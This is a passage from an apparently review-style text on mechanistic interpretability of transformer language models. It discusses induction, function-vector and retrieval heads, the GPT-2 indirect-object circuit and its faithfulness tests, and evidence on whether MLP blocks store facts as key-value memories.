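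Saanum and colleagues also found that induction heads in earlier layers are static, meaning they attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token, while some in later layers are adaptive and attend to what followed it in a similar context. In a prompt that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", an adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio", while a static head divided its attention about equally between "Antonio" and "Francisco".

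The adaptive heads depend on earlier heads for the context. In the same model, Saanum and colleagues removed a previous-token head in the layer just before an adaptive head. The adaptive head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right context. If the previous-token head had only marked each token with the one before it, removing it should have stopped the adaptive head from finding successors at all. The previous-token head therefore also carries information about a longer stretch of text. It copies from the previous position, but what it copies depends on what earlier layers have written there.

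### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that researchers running ablation studies had mistaken the effects of function vector heads for those of induction heads. Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold, tall: short" and ends with "early:". The model cannot get "late" by copying, because the word is not in the prompt. In 2023, two research groups found that some heads instead produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a prompt that contains no useful examples.

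To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts for one task, $\bar{a}^t$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average. The function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

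where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and *f* gives the model's output. This is activation patching in the denoising direction, with an average in place of a single run. It tests for an effect on the answer, whereas the prefix-matching score only describes attention.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry task information, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score overlapped by 5% to 15% in five models and not at all in the other seven. Even so, function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. Removing the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information.

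To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. The reverse still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

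How much induction heads matter depends on how in-context learning is defined. When Yin and Steinhardt used a measure like that of Olsson and colleagues, which compares a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference was less clear in the larger of these models. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' clear results in small models, although the two studies used different models and chose which heads to remove differently.

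Induction may still be important for learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that scored high on both measures, so they tested only heads that do induction and little else. The spared heads may still use prefix matching when they build a representation of the task. The tasks also differ from those in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, where the correct label, such as "Foo", always appears in the prompt, so a copying head can supply it. Yin and Steinhardt describe the correct answers in their tasks as absent from the prompt.

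Crosbie and Shutova's narrower test is also inconclusive. The labels follow similar tokens in every example, so blocking attention to the labels could also stop a head from using them to work out the task.

Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had earlier scored high on induction before that score fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from function-vector to induction. They suggest that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never scored high on induction.

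They also consider whether such heads perform both functions, with induction scores falling because the heads' attention becomes more varied. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially harms performance, which is evidence against this explanation. If heads do change function during training, studying a head early in training can't establish what it does in the finished model. The head could still count as a specialist module, since a workspace needs its modules to keep their functions only for the length of a task.

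### High scores without dependence

A head can have a high prefix-matching score without the model relying on it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each training method. Some models were trained only on ordinary text. Others were also trained on sequences of 20 random tokens followed by an exact or reversed copy. These sequences appeared before half of the ordinary texts at first, and their frequency fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

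The additional sequences reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve learning from examples. On standard benchmarks, the best of the 1-billion-parameter models with added sequences averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on ordinary text. On simple tasks such as capitalizing a word, the model trained only on ordinary text did best. Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This hurt learning from examples more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text, which had lower induction activity.

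Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the added sequences spread the same function over more heads that can replace one another. Removing a few heads does little damage whether a mechanism has many copies or the model hardly uses it, so their ablation can't distinguish between the two. It does show that the strength of a head's signature is a poor predictor of how much depends on it.

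MLP blocks complicate the comparison further. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the output of the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and, separately, the output of the MLP block in the same layer. He measured how each change affected a score for completing copied sequences, and compared the head's effect with the effects of 24 random heads. The last column gives the difference between the head's effect and those of the random heads, in standard deviations.

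| Model | Head removed | MLP block removed | Head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| gpt2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| gpt2-medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| opt-125m | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| opt-350m | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| pythia-70m | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| pythia-160m | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| pythia-410m | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Saldaña Ulloa points to pythia-70m, where removing the MLP block had a larger effect than removing the induction head (2.16 against 1.41), and concludes that induction heads contribute to in-context learning but do not dominate the MLP blocks. The table supports a more limited conclusion, because in all five models where removing the block had the larger effect, the head's effect was indistinguishable from that of a random head. In the three models where the head's effect was distinguishable, removing the head did more damage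 than removing the block. An MLP block is also much larger than one head and serves many purposes, so a large effect from removing it does not show that it does any copying.

Ablating a single induction head has the largest effect in pythia-70m and pythia-160m, but even there the effect is only about a tenth of the model's whole in-context score. In most of the other models it is close to zero, even though the heads have prefix-matching scores above 0.9. These small effects are consistent with several heads being able to do the same job, so ablating one head is a weak test of whether the function matters.

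Language models predict impossible strings of letters less well than real words. Saldaña Ulloa also measured this gap in pythia-160m, and it was 4.32 bits per byte with the top induction head in place and 4.36 without it. Sensitivity to spelling therefore doesn't depend on the head that the model uses most for copying. This is some evidence that the head does little else, though spelling is only one of many things it might have contributed to.

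### Retrieval heads

Long documents call for a kind of copying that induction alone does not explain. To answer "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" from a single sentence in 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, the model has to find that sentence by its relation to the question. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this ability to a small set of retrieval heads. The paper uses the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, in which the experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) at a random place in a long text and asks the model about it.

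Wu and colleagues define a head's retrieval score as the fraction of the needle's tokens that receive the head's highest attention at the step when the model generates them. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, the length of the text and the place of insertion, and counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1.

By this standard, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads in every model Wu and colleagues examined from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's result on the test dropped below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. On questions about recent news articles, which the model could not answer from memory, disabling retrieval heads cut a Mistral model's score by up to 23.1%, while disabling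 random heads made no significant difference.

Different retrieval heads copy different parts of the information a model retrieves. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied some part of the needle (the sentence hidden in a long text) in every test, while weaker heads were active only for certain words or texts. When Wu and colleagues disabled the strongest heads, the model recalled only part of the answer. For example, it mentioned eating a sandwich but not the park where the needle said to eat it. When they disabled more heads, the model made up a fluent but wrong answer, such as going to the beach.

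Disabling the heads also damaged step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question, but hardly affected answers given without intermediate steps. So the heads seem to matter much more when the model needs information from its input than when it answers from what it learned in training. This is good evidence that they have a distinct function on which other abilities depend.

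Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads differ from induction heads because induction heads search for repeated patterns, while retrieval heads select information according to the context. The retrieval score does not test for this difference. Once the model has written "eating a", an induction head can match those words in the needle and attend to "sandwich", which counts toward its retrieval score. Only the start of the answer clearly requires a head that uses the question. Some of the heads that Wu and colleagues found may therefore be adaptive induction heads, and separating the two would take a control like the one Yin and Steinhardt used.

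*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) optimizes retrieval heads to try to make language models better at handling long texts. It selects the heads as Wu and colleagues do, by the overlap between the tokens a head attends to most and the tokens the model copies from the needle, so it is also unclear which of the selected heads respond to the question and which only continue a match that has already begun.

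## How do name-mover heads work with other heads?

An induction head works with one earlier head, but some behaviours need a longer chain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced such a chain in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues attributed the choice to 26 heads. Tan and colleagues call this study the canonical worked example of finding a circuit of heads.

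Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit finds the right answer by listing the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

That measure compares only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% on the task, presumably because the name must score higher than every other token to count as correct. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

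### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues traced the connections between heads with path patching, which they introduced in this study. They replaced what a head sent to a target with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. If this lowered the lead of "Mary", the head mattered to that target. They started with the logits as the target, then targeted the heads they had found, and continued back to the heads that detect the repeated name.

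The table lists the seven classes roughly in the order they act. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The last column gives the lead of "Mary" after knocking out that class and all heads outside the circuit. The complete circuit gives a lead of 3.10.

| Class | Heads | Contribution in the example | Lead without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position | 0.60 |
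| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" | 1.31 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals the repetition | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | 2.11 |
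| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | 4.07 |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing | – |

A name mover copies the name it attends to. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's confidence, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

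The S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers attend to, because they change the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, attention shifted from "Mary" back to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on *which name* to avoid or *which position* to avoid, so the experimenters replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed one kind of information and kept the other. The resulting lead of the indirect object is approximately

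$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where *P* is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. *T* is 1 if the heads pass on the right name to avoid, 0 if they pass on an unrelated name, and −1 if they pass on the other name. With unrelated names in the same positions, the measured lead was still 2.45. With the correct name but the wrong position it was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

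The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Corrupting it in their outputs reduced the lead at least 88% as much as corrupting the S-inhibition heads' outputs did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads match the earlier "John" as usual. On repeated text, their output raises the logit of the next word, but here the S-inhibition heads use it as a pointer to the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is built.

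The circuit analysis also left the MLP blocks largely unexplained. Knocking out the first block makes the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any other single block does little, but removing all the blocks after the first lowers the correct name's lead to −1.1. The 26 heads account for how information moves between positions, but they can't do the task without the MLP blocks. The classes of heads also depend on one another. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers still copy names but no longer reliably copy the right one, so the whole chain is a better candidate for a specialist module than any one class.

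### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. They replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about repetition but keeps the grammar of the template. This reduced the lead from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's.

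A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One of them alone would pass the faithfulness test. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit *C* and the model *M* to respond alike when the experimenter removes the same set of heads *K* from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

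where *F* is the average lead of the indirect object. In the example, removing the subcircuit one has found leaves nothing in *C* but a working copy in *M*, and the difference is large.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit behaved like the full model when the same heads were removed from both. The circuit has about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst cases by adding heads one at a time, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead for the correct name. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and they could not interpret such mixtures.

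*Minimality* requires every head to make a difference in at least one setting. Every head passed, but the threshold was only about 1% of the original lead. For example, head 11.9 changed the lead from 0.45 to 0.41 after the experimenters had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

A simpler circuit leaves out the negative and backup heads, one duplicate-token head and two induction heads, which halves the number of heads to 13. It is more faithful than the full circuit, since its lead differs from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46. The full circuit does better on completeness for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but both do about equally badly in the worst-case search. Choosing by faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit, even though it omits heads that the model demonstrably uses.

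### What do name movers specialize in?

The name movers could be specialized for names, for sentences about giving, or for copying in general. The copying test used only names, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. But Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and backup name movers also raise the logit of the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests that they copy more than names.

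Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with a task that involves no people. After one worked example, the model reads that a table holds "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must give the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the task. They first confirmed that the medium model has a circuit for names similar to the small model's.

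Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The same mover heads copied names and colours, but the model chose among the options differently in each task. The name task relied on three inhibition heads and a negative mover, while the colour task relied on three content-gatherer heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the question and pass on which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Blocking random heads' attention in the same way made no difference.

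GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only half the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colour words instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously correct answer became wrong.

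This experiment only demonstrates how the heads connect, because the experimenters had to supply the wrong colours themselves. Redirecting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as expected for a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This result is more informative because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right one, as the circuit for names predicts.

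The overlap is much lower for other kinds of task. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model needs a later year, and MLP blocks do most of the comparison. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit also belong to the circuit for names. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", a quarter of the components are shared, including four of the seven mover heads. The movers attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. Early MLP blocks have already added information to the position of "France", and the movers extract part of it. "Copying" is too narrow a description of these heads, because they move information that earlier layers have stored at the position they attend to. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, report that a single name mover contains several overlapping subfunctions.

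The name and colour tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were the same in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for names still acted as movers or negative movers on the colour task, so they had a similar function on both tasks. Heads with the same class name can also behave differently across models. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium lowers the logit of the subject, which helps the model, while those in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer.

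*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that one should not assume either that heads will be reused in a new setting or that they won't. It found that a symbolic task and a natural-language task shared some heads, but both required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might only process the answer. The same may be true of the heads shared by the name and colour tasks, since both tasks end with a choice from a list in the prompt.

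The evidence suggests that mover heads are general-purpose heads that transfer selected information to the end of the prompt. They do not fit well with workspace theories, which usually distinguish modules by the kind of information they handle, such as faces, because mover heads are distinguished by the operation they perform.

### Heads that detect repetition

The step that detects a repeated name also applies beyond the name task. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2 small for heads that test whether a token has appeared before. For example, such a head should attend from the second "doctor" in a sentence to the first. Three heads in layers 0 and 1 did so. Their attention from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence was 53 to 146 times their attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. None of the three is an induction head or a previous-token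 head.

Balogh compares these heads to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member, but it sometimes gives a false alarm by reporting an item that isn't in the set. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 gave false alarms for at most 4% of new tokens, even when the text contained 180 different ones. Head 1.11 gave false alarms for 63% of new tokens after five different tokens, and for all new tokens after 50.

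Balogh's three heads are duplicate-token heads by his own comparison, although he first presents them as distinct from those as well. They rank first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small on the score for duplicate-token heads, and he acknowledges that they were already known. His contribution is to show that they respond to repeated words of any kind, and more broadly than other high-ranking duplicate-token heads do.

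Balogh's results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues on head 3.0, one of only three duplicate-token heads in the original circuit. Wang and colleagues found that it had one of the three highest duplicate-token scores on random sequences. Balogh ranks it 50th of 144 and finds that it attends to earlier text whether or not the current token has occurred there. The disagreement shows how much a head's label can depend on the test.

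Balogh also replaced the outputs of his three heads and head 3.0 with their averages. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one, so the heads matter at least as much when no word repeats. Balogh reasonably concludes that they are specialized in their behaviour but not "functionally modular".

### Altered prompts

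The rule that Wang and colleagues proposed fails when both names occur twice. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, the share of cases in which the model preferred the subject rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. They had predicted this from the circuit, though they admit that someone could have found such prompts without it. The model was still right about three quarters of the time on prompts for which the rule doesn't determine an answer.

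In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts that mentioned the indirect object two or three times.

| Prompt | Lead in the full model | Lead in the original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
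| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit outperformed the model because of how the experimenters isolated it. In the original prompts, only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes input to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". In the new prompts, "Mary" also repeats, and in the full model S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". The knockout removes the second "Mary" from the duplicate-token heads' input, so "John" is the only repeated name that reaches the S-inhibition heads, and the circuit gets the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject.

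Repeating the path patching on these prompts to see how the model handles them turned up the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections. Each extra mention of "Mary" adds 10, so the overlap with the original circuit is 92% with two mentions and 85% with three. The new circuits reproduce a little under 80% of the model's lead for the correct name. Part of the choice between the two repeated names seems to happen in head 2.2. This head attends more to the token after whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

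This is good evidence that the heads keep their functions when one or two sentences are added to the prompt, which is a small change. It is weaker evidence for the original rule, because the model uses the same heads to reach the right answer on prompts where the rule gives none. Wang and colleagues therefore identified the heads more reliably than the algorithm the heads carry out.

### Objections to circuit explanations

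S2 Hacking is one example of a general problem. A circuit's score depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six choices that such a test requires, including the size of the components, whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, what to substitute for the removed parts, and whether to intervene at every token position. Seven earlier circuit studies each made a different combination of these choices. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads at particular positions, which is a less strict test of the connections.

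A circuit's score is meaningful if the experimenter states which task it measures, because different ablations give the circuit different tasks. Replacing the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names leaves the general processing of the sentence intact, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The 87% figure measures how well the 26 heads do this, and doesn't show that they would perform that well without the rest of the model.

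A different objection is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every subnetwork and found many that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they could assign logical operations to the neurons in several ways that fit the neurons' activity. They also started from two different algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one part of the network.

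These networks contain no attention heads, and a function with two binary inputs has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. An explanation of a language model has to match the model's behavior across thousands of varied sentences, so there may be far fewer that fit equally well. The problem still appears in GPT-2 small, where circuits of 13 and 26 heads both pass the faithfulness test.

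Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do or allows someone to control it. The circuit for names does well by that standard, since it predicted which prompts would confuse GPT-2 small and how redirecting the inhibition heads would affect GPT-2 medium. Another reply is to adopt stricter criteria, such as completeness, which rules out a circuit that omits a redundant copy but doesn't determine which of two interpretations of the same heads is correct. They also point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence. For the name movers, such evidence comes from their attention, their weights and the effects of patching them.

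The pragmatic reply is not enough to support a claim about specialist modules, because such a claim is about which parts perform the task as well as whether the explanation is useful. The evidence that certain heads move information and others steer those heads is considerably stronger than the evidence that the circuit consists of exactly these 26 heads.

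## Do MLP blocks store facts as key-value memories?

Mover heads can complete "The capital of France is" because early MLP blocks have already added information at the position of "France". A popular explanation is that an MLP block is a memory that responds to certain inputs by adding stored information. Researchers use this idea to support three claims: that MLP blocks matter for recalling facts, that a block works as a memory, and that each fact has its own place in the network. The evidence for the third claim is much weaker than for the first two.

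### One key and one value per neuron

The formula for an MLP block, $\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$, splits into one term per neuron. Let $k_i$ be row *i* of *K* and $v_i$ row *i* of *V*. Multiplying the stream vector *x* by $K^{\top}$ gives one number per neuron, $x \cdot k_i$, which is large when *x* points in the same direction as $k_i$. After *f* has acted on these numbers, multiplying by *V* adds up the rows of *V*, each weighted by its neuron's result:

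$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key, $v_i$ a value and the weight $f(x \cdot k_i)$ a memory coefficient. An MLP block's keys and values are fixed after training, whereas an attention head's depend on the current text. The memory coefficients also don't have to sum to 1, unlike attention weights.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the block has two neurons, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (-1, 2)$. After the unembedding, the first value raises the logit of "Paris" by 2, the second raises that of "Rome" by 2, and each raises that of "city" by 1.5. The function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero.

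| Input | Coefficient of key 1 | Coefficient of key 2 | "Paris" | "Rome" | "city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | +6 | 0 | +4.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |

The first input matches only the first key, because its dot product with the second key is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, which *f* turns into zero. The block works like a lookup table and promotes "Paris". The second input matches both keys equally, and the block promotes "city", although it is not the top token for either value.

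This rewriting is algebra, so it applies to every MLP block, even one with random weights. Similarly, *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a mild mathematical condition, any MLP computes the same function as a memory that compares each new input with a set of example inputs and returns a weighted sum of the examples' outputs. So we learn nothing about what training has put in a block by calling it a memory in this sense. Finding that out requires testing whether the keys match recognizable things and whether the values hold useful responses.

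Wang and Sato construct a two-layer transformer whose MLP block is a key-value memory by design. Each token in the vocabulary has a neuron whose key is the token's embedding and whose value holds the log-probabilities that the block adds to the logits. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the block never raises a token's logit, and the model predicts the right answer because the block lowers that answer's logit the least.

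Many current language models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron's coefficient is $(a_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$, where σ is again a simple non-linear function. Each neuron therefore has two keys, $a_i$ and $g_i$. The factor $a_i \cdot x$ can be negative, so the same neuron can add its value in one context and subtract it in another.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP block, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten keys at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then described any pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25.

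The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and 65% to 80% of the examples fit a pattern. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text ending partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Surface patterns like a shared last word dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of meaning or topic were more common from layer 10 up. A test without annotators gave a similar result, since removing the last word changed the coefficients less in the upper layers.

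Three examples out of 25 is a low threshold, and Geva and colleagues assumed that random sentences would rarely reach it, without testing this against a control group. The method also examines only the inputs that activate each key most strongly, which may not represent the many that activate it more weakly. When a key has several patterns, they may still be related. For example, one key's two patterns were text that ends in "press" and text about the press.

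The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value to a ranking of tokens, as if it were the final stream vector, and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the key's strongest example. They almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 upward and reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Keys and values in upper layers are therefore related, but the tokens still did not match for more than 96% of neurons. Values in lower layers may hold information for later layers to use, which a ranking of output tokens would not show.

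The clearest matches were set phrases. One value in layer 15 favoured "part", and "part" was the next word in 46 of the 50 examples that most strongly activated its key, as in "owing in large part". This is a kind of memory for wording, but the experiment did not test whether any neuron stored a fact.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a block. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top token differed from every value's top token, as with "city" in the example. When it did match one, it was often a common word such as "the". Geva and colleagues also found that when a block changed the model's leading prediction, the new prediction was usually a compromise between the block's output and what was already in the stream, and rarely the block's own top token. A block therefore seems to make many small adjustments far more often than it looks up a single entry.

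### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer left blank and scored each MLP neuron at the blank's position. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the activation to *w*, the score is

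$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activation. As defined, it equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would drop if the experimenter set that one neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

Some of the high-scoring neurons might handle grammar or wording, so the study used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" for each of 27,738 facts. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09.

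Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their strong activation had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons were more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (0.485) than on texts that mentioned only the subject (0.019).

The study's design partly explains why each fact appears to have its own location. Dai and colleagues adjusted the selection threshold for each relation until two to five neurons remained per fact, so the small number was their choice. They selected neurons for their effect on the answer, so the effect of zeroing them is unsurprising. They also searched only MLP neurons at one position, so they could not have found a contribution from attention heads. The web texts are better evidence because they were not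 used to select the neurons.

Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the values of the fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They also weakened a whole relation by zeroing the values of 20 neurons associated with places of birth. This doubled perplexity on birthplaces and raised perplexity on other relations by 1.1%.

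*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that such neurons hold knowledge. The original results also give reason for doubt. A fact shares about 30% of its neurons with another fact that has the same relation, so some may represent the relation or the type of answer, such as a city. Removing the neurons leaves most of the answer's probability intact, and two thirds of the attempts to rewrite a fact failed.

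Researchers have also looked for knowledge neurons in models that process both images and text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) evaluates a set of neurons by how much it affects the target knowledge and how little it affects other knowledge. Both measures are necessary because the neurons found by an earlier method affected other knowledge least but also had less effect on the target, which suggests that they had no strong connection to any particular knowledge.

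### Causal tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. In the first run, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting the correct answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run, then measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

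Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

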